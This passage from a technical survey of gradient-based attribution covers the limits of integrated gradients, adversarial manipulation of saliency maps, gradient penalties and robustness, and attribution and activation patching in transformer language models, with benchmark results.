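Integrated gradients gives 1 in all three cases, although a small increase in the input raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The proof shows more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, one can construct a model that has both by changing its behaviour further from the input. This requires a reference input outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to include such constructions, such as ReLU networks.

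The attribution of 1 is correct as a contribution, because the score did rise by 1 from the reference input. But people mistakenly read such attributions as answers to local questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The plain gradient can answer some of these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond from those that hardly do, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. The result for the gradient follows from the definition of a derivative and does not cover larger changes.

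The theorem is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether trained networks behave like the constructed ones. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested how well each attribution method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

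The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. People usually look at regions of a saliency map, and a method that is useless for single pixels could still be useful for regions. The result does show that the guarantee for tiny changes may not extend to a change of 10%.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the network on altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values for it. If the score can't change faster than a rate $L$, the probability of detecting an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ is

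$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

with no false alarms. For $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Checking whether a network responds to a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

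## How easily can a gradient map be altered, and does training help?

In the two-input network from the first section, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) raises the score only from 1.99 to 2.02, but changes the gradient from (−1, 3) to (0, 2). The gradient changes this much because the step crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, where one ReLU switches off and another switches on.

How far a gradient moves depends on the curvature of the score. For a small change $\delta$ in the input of a smooth network,

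$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature sits entirely in the creases between them. The prediction doesn't reveal how close the nearest crease is.

Nielsen and colleagues hold that a small change to the input should not change an attribution much if the decision stays the same. The plain gradient can meet this requirement only where the network has little curvature, so robustness depends on the network as well as the method.

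### Altering the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for imperceptible changes to an image that would alter its saliency map but not its predicted label. They limited how much each pixel value could change, took 300 small steps in the direction that most altered the map, and kept the image whose map had changed most among those that still had the original label. A ReLU network's map is constant within each linear piece of the network, which gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with softplus activations and tested the resulting images on the original.

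They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. One attack lowered the ranking of the map's top pixels, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the map to a cloud above the truck. The attacks changed no labels and hardly changed the network's confidence.

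Random noise alone disturbed the ranking of pixels. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This was true of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the maps, while the attacks shifted it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

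Ghorbani and colleagues blame the large number of inputs as well as the curvature. Suppose the score is $g(w^\top x)$, a single unit with a smooth activation. The relative change in each entry of the gradient is then

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If an attacker changes every input by $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When the $d$ weights are equally large and their squares sum to 1, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or about $388\epsilon$ for an image with 150,528 values, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large one.

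This example is limited because the gradient of a single unit is always a multiple of $w$, so the attack changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. Changing the pattern takes several units, as in the two-input network. With a single unit, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the score most. In deeper networks the two directions can be at right angles, which lets an attacker change the map without changing the prediction.

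The gradient is correct before and after such an attack, as Ghorbani and colleagues stress. It describes how the network responds to tiny changes at two different inputs, and those responses really do differ. The map with the bright cloud misleads only someone who reads it as the reason the network recognised a truck.

### Steering the map to a chosen picture

An attacker can also choose the whole map in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another image's map spell out a sentence announcing the manipulation. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output, they looked for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

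$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. On VGG-16, the researchers attacked 100 images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, every image kept its predicted class, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth. The attack also worked on three other networks.

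Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In the two-input network, the points (0.99, 1) and (1.03, 1.01) both score exactly 2, but the line of equal scores has a corner between them, so the gradient turns by 18 degrees. An attacker can change the gradient without changing the score by moving along the surface to where it bends.

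For networks with softplus activations, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far it can turn. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are nearby inputs with the same score, then

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the softplus. The theorem requires the gradient to stay away from zero. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound becomes useless, as expected, because a ReLU has a corner.

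*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which returns below, derives a similar bound for a single unit $H(w^\top x)$ without fixing the score:

$$\lVert \nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x)\rVert \le \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

For a softplus, the largest value of $H''$ is $\beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the bound. The corresponding bound for integrated gradients grows with the distance to the reference input. Yet Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest method to attack. The bounds cover the worst case and don't predict which method is easiest to attack.

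### Smoothing the network while explaining it

Since the bound shrinks with $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing every ReLU with a softplus when computing the map, and leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. In the two-input network this has the following effect:

| Activation used for the map | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) |
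| Softplus, β = 100 | (−0.73, 2.73) | (−0.27, 2.27) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (−0.62, 2.38) | (−0.62, 2.38) |

At $\beta = 1$ the two maps agree to two decimals, but neither is the gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

On the attacked images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map for all six methods, and a value around 1 worked well. Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, had the same effect. For a network with one layer, the researchers proved that the two remedies are equivalent if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. The softplus version takes much less computation because it needs only one backward pass. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but maps smoothed either way were much harder to alter than the unsmoothed map.

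Dombrowski and colleagues observed that a small $\beta$, besides making their gradient maps more stable, made them look more like those of guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. Maps from those methods look clean partly because the methods recover the image or average away information about the class. A heavily smoothed gradient could be stable for the same reason, and Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out.

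### Altering the network

Someone who controls the network can alter its maps by retraining it, without changing the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income predictor relies on race. The developer leaves the bias in place and trains the network a little further so that its maps no longer show the bias. This training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on maps that differ from the ones the developer wants.

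In one version, the penalty rewards maps that highlight the frame of the image whatever the image contains. These are the results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, with the last column based on 10,000 validation images:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps successfully altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

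The researchers set the threshold for success themselves, but the example maps show the effect clearly. Swapping the maps of two classes was harder. A penalty on relevance maps swapped those for elephants and fire engines in about 95% of test images on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether altered networks really do rely on the areas their new maps highlight, such as the frame. They removed pixels from the images given to a DenseNet121 altered with a penalty that suppressed the pixels originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the original map's order hurt the altered network about as much as the original one. Removing them in the new map's order did less damage than removing them in a random order. Removal tests have the faults described in the previous section, but a ranking worse than random is hard to explain if the new map is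 right.

Comparing several methods may expose the manipulation, though not reliably. When the penalty targeted Grad-CAM, relevance maps at a late layer moved to the frame in fewer than 6% of images. When it targeted those relevance maps instead, gradient maps at the same layer also moved to the frame in 67% to 88% of images, depending on the network.

Averaging offers some protection here too. To get a convincingly false SmoothGrad map from VGG19, the researchers had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy. Training against adversarial examples did not prevent the manipulation. A ResNet50 trained this way kept its accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, while the highlighted area in its Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame of the image.

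### Why the data leave the gradient open

These attacks succeed because training data say little about most directions in which an image can change. Suppose two features are equal in every real example, so that the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The following three scores then agree on all the data:

| Score | Gradient | Squared length of the gradient | Share of it pointing off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
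| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| $-9x_1 + 10x_2$ | (−9, 10) | 181 | 99.7% |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0% |

No test on real examples can tell these three apart. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes the argument using a theorem from differential geometry. Real images lie on a thin curved surface, called the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values. The theorem lets one extend a function defined on that surface to the surrounding space and freely choose its derivatives at right angles to the surface.

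Explaining probabilities instead of logits protects against a function added to every logit, but it doesn't help here. The probabilities stay the same only on the data, so their gradients can change too.

### Penalising the gradient

The table also suggests that training with a penalty on the gradient's length could help. Among all linear scores that agree with the data, the penalty would select $(x_1+x_2)/2$, because it has the shortest gradient, and that gradient points along the data.

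Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on the input gradient. In one common form, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method's other name is *double backpropagation*, because training has to differentiate a gradient. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives the reasoning behind it. Many attacks on predictions use the same noisy gradients that people find hard to read, so smoother gradients with fewer extreme values might improve both robustness and readability.

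Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. People also rated the mistakes caused by examples made to fool the penalised networks as more understandable. Ross and Doshi-Velez report that the penalised networks' gradients were easier to interpret as reasons for the predictions.

*Adversarial training* pursues the same aim by attacking the network while it learns:

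$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

At each step of adversarial training, the computer searches for the change $\delta$, of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel value, that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image. To first order, this change raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so adversarial training is also roughly a gradient penalty. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to favour a few large entries over many small ones, which may be one reason the resulting maps have fewer bright pixels.

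One can also train a model against attacks on its gradient map. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did this for handwritten digits. The maps became much harder to alter, accuracy hardly changed, and the maps of unaltered digits looked better too.

### Why do robust networks have clearer maps?

Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have gradients in which a person can recognise the object, although nobody trained them for this. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

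Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from the distance between an image and the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w^\top x$, this distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. A robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image or its negative. The two-input network behaves in the same way at (2, 1), because it has no biases. If a positive score means "dog", the boundary is 0.32 away, and $|\nabla S\cdot x|/\lVert\nabla S\rVert$, which the researchers call the *alignment*, is also 0.32.

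Etmann and colleagues tested whether this carries over to deep networks by training 16 digit classifiers and several versions of ResNet50 with gradient penalties of different strengths. More robust networks had a higher median alignment, although on the digits the increase eventually levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they found no visible correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment. The signed product of image and gradient had a median close to zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it. The alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded, as gradient × input does. Their account describes an average trend in image classifiers but doesn't explain why a particular map shows a dog.

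In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) relate the gradient to the *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to this boundary, so it shows exactly what separates the classes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the piece containing an image $x$ may not reach the boundary, so the gradient at $x$ may not be perpendicular to it. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradient at $x$ differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point $x'$ by at most $\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert$.

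They measured this difference on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using several attacks to find a boundary point close to each image. The difference averaged 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet50 and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Some of that drop may be due only to smaller gradients in the robust networks, since the measure is a plain distance.

A second result fits poorly with the idea that closeness to the nearest boundary makes a map clear. In the ordinary network, the gradient at the boundary and the gradient at the image both put 47% of their attribution inside the object's bounding box. If closeness were the reason, the gradient at the boundary should have done better. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of boundary isn't enough. They propose integrated gradients with the boundary point as the reference input, which collects gradients from several nearby pieces.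 In the ordinary network, this raised the share inside the box from 50% with ordinary integrated gradients to 54%. In a robust network, it raised the share from 65% to 74%.

Srinivas and colleagues, who compared classifier gradients with those of diffusion models, also base their explanation on the data manifold. They call a network *off-manifold robust* if noise that leaves the manifold changes its output much less than noise in general does. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies almost along the manifold. In the proof, noise $u$ of variance $\sigma^2$ changes the output by $\nabla f\cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. Noise restricted to directions off the manifold gives the same expression, but with only the off-manifold part of the gradient. The last column of the table above shows the ratio of the two.

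Robust training treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why it should remove only the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. One of their arguments is that losing sensitivity along the manifold increases the classification loss, while losing it in other directions does not, which is why training favors the score $(x_1+x_2)/2$. In their experiments, networks trained with gradient penalties, noise smoothing or adversarial examples showed off-manifold robustness, and networks with more of it had gradients more like those of a diffusion model.

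They also prove that if the background is statistically independent of the class, the best possible classifier ignores it, so the classifier's gradient lies only on the *signal*, the part of the image that carries information about the class. The proof has to assume how this ideal classifier behaves away from real images, where the data don't define it, so they use a model of noisy data. The split into signal and background also breaks down when a data set has many varied classes, because almost any background then carries some information about the class.

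This seems the most complete of the three accounts, since it explains why one change in training affects both robustness and the maps. It also implies that a clear map may not show the object. If snow predicts "husky" in the training data, the snow is part of the signal, and a robust network's gradient should highlight it. More robustness is not always better. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the maps differently.

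### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from 2026, tested what adversarial training does to several qualities of a map at once. It compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, and with adversarially trained ones that blur their own hidden channels. The blur sits after the first block of layers. If $A$ stands for the channels there, the network passes on

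$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

where $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur over a 3 by 3 window and the convolution learns how to mix the blurred channels. Adding $A$ itself preserves the fine detail. The blur is meant to damp rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient.

The study measured four properties on 1,000 test images per data set, all of which the three networks classified correctly. The *Gini index* is near 1 when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Structural similarity compares the maps of an image with and without added noise. ROAD, the removal test with realistic replacements, measures faithfulness. *Relative output stability* divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest result among nearby images with the same prediction, so lower values are better.

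These are the results for the plain gradient, with ordinary, adversarial and blurred adversarial training in that order:

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

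Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three data sets and more similar under noise, and the blur improved the similarity further. Faithfulness didn't suffer. With the blur, the ROAD score (higher is better) exceeded the ordinary network's by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNette. But relative output stability got worse on every data set. The blur recovered about two thirds of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network still scored better on all three. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern in the main results. But the study reports both 4.36 and 4.16 for the blurred CIFAR-10 network, and the ordinary network's 4.25 lies between them, so differences of this size deserve little weight.

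The study presents the worse stability as a drawback of adversarial training, but part of it may come from how stability is measured. The measure divides by the change in the network's logits, and a robust network's logits change less when the image changes. It also divides each pixel's change in attribution by the pixel's original attribution, which is close to zero for most pixels of a sparse map. A network with sparse maps and steady logits could therefore score badly even if its maps changed no more than before. The rise in structural similarity also fits this explanation.

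The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. Agreement that the map made them trust the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When shown all three maps together, 58% chose the blurred network's as the easiest to understand. Yet the networks with the higher trust ratings were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on both data sets.

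As with the smoothed ReLUs earlier, a clearer map from a retrained network explains only that network. The accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary network is right and the blurred one wrong on at least 29.7% of the ImageNette test images, and for those images the clearer map explains a different prediction from the ordinary network's.

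## How are gradients used to attribute the output of language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, so one can differentiate its logits as one would an image classifier's. But a logit has no derivative with respect to an input token, because a token such as "dog" can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

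The model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. Every later step is differentiable, so backpropagation can run from the output back to the embeddings. For a token with embedding $e$, it returns a vector $g$ with one derivative for each entry of $e$, often thousands.

Colouring a word by its attribution requires reducing this vector to a single number. The norm $\lVert g\rVert$ is the counterpart of the plain gradient. It is unsigned and measures how fast the logit would change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction. The dot product $g\cdot e$ is gradient × input, a signed estimate of how much the logit would fall if the embedding were set to zero.

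The norm of a token's gradient and the dot product of that gradient with the token's embedding can rank tokens in opposite orders. A token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (1, 2) has a gradient norm of 2.24 and a dot product of 0. A token with the embedding (3, 0) and the gradient (1, 0) has a gradient norm of 1 and a dot product of 3.

Neither number corresponds to an edit that someone could make to the text, because no token has an embedding of zero or one extremely close to that of "dog". Someone could replace a token with another whose embedding is $e'$, and $g\cdot(e'-e)$ estimates the effect. But the replacement changes the embedding by a large amount, so the estimate can be far off.

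### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest target for attribution is the logit of the token the model wrote. A *contrastive* target is instead the difference between that logit and another token's. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive targets to study models' mistakes in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. One model was told to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it began "In the land of thy golden halls,". Many things raise the logit of a comma at that point, including ordinary grammar. Subtracting the logit of " and" from the comma's removes whatever raises both equally and leaves what made the model choose the comma.

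If $h$ is the model's last hidden state and $u_t$ holds the output weights for token $t$, the difference is

$$S_a - S_b = h\cdot(u_a - u_b),$$

so a contrastive attribution still needs only one backward pass. As with image classifiers, someone has to choose the alternative, but the choice seems to matter only moderately. When Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, about 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive attributions stayed the same on average.

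A language model generates its answer one token at a time and adds each token to its own input. An answer of 200 tokens is 200 predictions, each with its own gradient over the prompt and the tokens already generated. Averaging the resulting attributions gives one score per prompt token, but it mixes decisive predictions with routine ones, such as the second half of a long word. It can also understate the prompt's influence. If an instruction shaped the opening sentence and the rest of the answer followed from that sentence, the later tokens are attributed mostly to the opening sentence. Tan and colleagues avoid averaging by explaining only the first token at which an answer goes wrong.

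### Where gradient × input goes wrong in a transformer

Gradient × input values add up to the score in a ReLU network without biases. This fails for some parts of transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models.

One of them is normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation, and RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. If someone multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a positive number $k$, the divisor grows by the same factor and the output stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If the score depends on $x$ only through this layer, then $S(kx) = S(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

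$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

Most current language models normalise the last hidden state just before computing the logits. Because of this normalisation, the gradient × input products for that state add up to zero, however high the logit is. The state is the sum of everything the layers have added at that position, so the direct contributions of all layers, measured this way, cancel exactly. At earlier layers the cancellation is only partial, because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

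Suppose a hidden state of (3, 4) is divided by its length of 5, and the score is 10 times the first entry of the result, or 6. The gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state is (1.28, −0.96). The second value is correctly negative, because raising the second entry lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first entry after normalisation. But multiplying each entry by its gradient gives 3.84 and −3.84, which sum to 0 rather than to the score of 6.

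Attention causes a different error. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average $\sum_i A_i v_i$ of value vectors from the tokens so far. The weights $A_i$ come from a softmax over how well each token's *key* matches the current position's *query*. Because the weights and values both depend on the input, gradient × input can count their product twice. For example, if $f(x) = x\cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9 but the derivative is 6, so gradient × input gives 18. Many models have the same problem in their *gates*, where they multiply two vectors computed from the same hidden state.

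The attention softmax also saturates. If two tokens have matching scores of 5 and 0, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the derivative of the larger weight with respect to its own score is only 0.007. A small change to the first token's score therefore barely changes the weights, but removing that token would shift all the attention to the second.

### Treating some factors as constants

The usual fix changes only the backward pass, treating certain factors as constants even though they depend on the input. In the example above, holding the divisor at 5 turns the score into $2x_1$. The modified gradient is (2, 0), and multiplying each entry by its input gives 6 and 0, which add up to the score.

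The modified gradient divides up the score correctly but no longer describes the model's response to every small change. Setting the second entry to zero would raise the score from 6 to 10. The true gradient predicts most of that rise, while the modified one predicts no change. Setting the first entry to zero would lower the score by 6. The modified gradient predicts that drop exactly, while the true one predicts a drop of 3.84.

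Ali and colleagues proposed such rules for normalisation and attention in 2022. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP (2024) treats attention differently. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list rules for the main parts of a transformer, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, set out the AttnLRP version:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Change in the backward pass |
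|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / divisor | Divisor constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) constant |
| Gate | product of two factors | Half the usual derivative |
| Attention, Ali and colleagues | sum of A · v | Weights A constant |
| Attention, AttnLRP | sum of A · v | Half the usual derivative at the query–key product and at A · v, true derivative at the softmax |
| Weighted sums | W x | None |

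GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU that multiply their input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. Treating this factor as a constant when computing the gradient replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation does in image networks. For GELU at $x = -1$, the slope is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16, so the two can differ in sign.

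The program marks the chosen factors as constants and runs ordinary backpropagation once. To compute a token's relevance at the embeddings or any later layer, it multiplies the token's hidden state there elementwise by the modified gradient and sums the entries.

When attention weights are treated as constants, the attribution covers what a head carried from one token to another but not why it attended to that token. If a verb causes a head to attend to a name, the name gets all the credit. AttnLRP also gives the verb some credit, though Tan and colleagues note that it no longer strictly preserves total relevance from layer to layer.

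### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Much gradient-based work on language models attributes the output to internal components instead of words. The standard experiment is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures how much the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly, but it requires a separate run for each component. In Arora and colleagues' tests, this took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task.

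*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together. If $n$ is a component's activation and $L$ is the output measure, the estimate is

$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{original}}.$$

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Arora and colleagues point out that this is gradient × input. The activation from the other prompt replaces the zero reference.

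It therefore has the same problem with normalisation. If the hidden state (3, 4) from the example becomes (−3, 4), the score falls from 6 to −6, a change of −12. The true gradient predicts a change of 1.28 × (−6) = −7.68, and the modified gradient predicts 2 × (−6) = −12. In this example, the modified gradient is exact for any replacement of the same length, because the divisor stays constant. This may explain part of its advantage when the replacement changes a whole hidden state.

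*RelP* (relevance patching) is attribution patching with the modified gradient instead of the true one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "When Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They built 100 pairs of prompts, swapping the two names in the second prompt of each pair, and measured the output as the difference between two logits. They then correlated both methods' estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations. The table gives the correlations for five of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second. The *residual stream* is the running sum to which every layer adds its output, and *MLPs* are the blocks of weighted sums and activation functions between attention layers.

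| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, where both methods did well. The gain was very large for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models and small for most attention outputs. These experiments used no special rule for attention.

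The results are weakest on the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. RelP's correlation with the true effects there is 0.55 to 0.62, so it accounts for only 30% to 39% of their variation. One model of that size isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason, and all the results come from a single task with rigid templates.

The goal of a second experiment was to find the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. These parts were features from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable pieces. The sets of features selected with RelP preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those selected using integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP required far less computation.

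### Choosing components that work together

A method that accurately estimates the effects of single replacements may still select a poor set of components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests these selections directly. A method ranks a model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces all other activations with those from a different prompt. It measures the share of the original logit difference that remains for selections from 0.1% to 100% of the components, then takes the area under the curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores above 1 are possible because removing components that reduce the logit difference can raise it above its original value.

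In September 2026, Arora and colleagues compared many methods on the benchmark, using 12 combinations of task and model, with models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows a stricter measure they added. It counts how often the selection still ranks the right answer higher, giving much more weight to small selections.

| Method | Gradients per example | Area under the curve | Compactness |
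|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 1 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
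| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Gradient × input scores close to random on this benchmark. Integrated gradients with ten steps scores nearly three times as high, and thirty steps do no better than ten. Expected gradients reaches the same level with one gradient per example, taken at a random point between the two prompts. One gradient is enough because the benchmark averages over 100 to 1,000 examples of a task. For a single prompt, the result from one random point would be much noisier.

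RelP does far worse here than its correlations suggest, partly because Arora and colleagues used the attention rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had left out. On the task with the two names, RelP scored 0.25 on GPT-2 Small with the rule and 1.41 without it.

But on Qwen2.5-0.5B it scored 0.25 either way, although its correlations on the closely related Qwen2-0.5B were 0.92 or higher. The two measures can differ because ranking one indispensable component near the bottom makes most selections fail but barely changes a correlation over many components. The rankings of weak and strong methods did differ mainly on MLP blocks rather than attention heads.

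On this benchmark's public test set, ranking components by actually replacing each one and measuring the effect scored 0.16 lower on average than the expected gradients method. Replacing components one at a time misses those that can stand in for each other.

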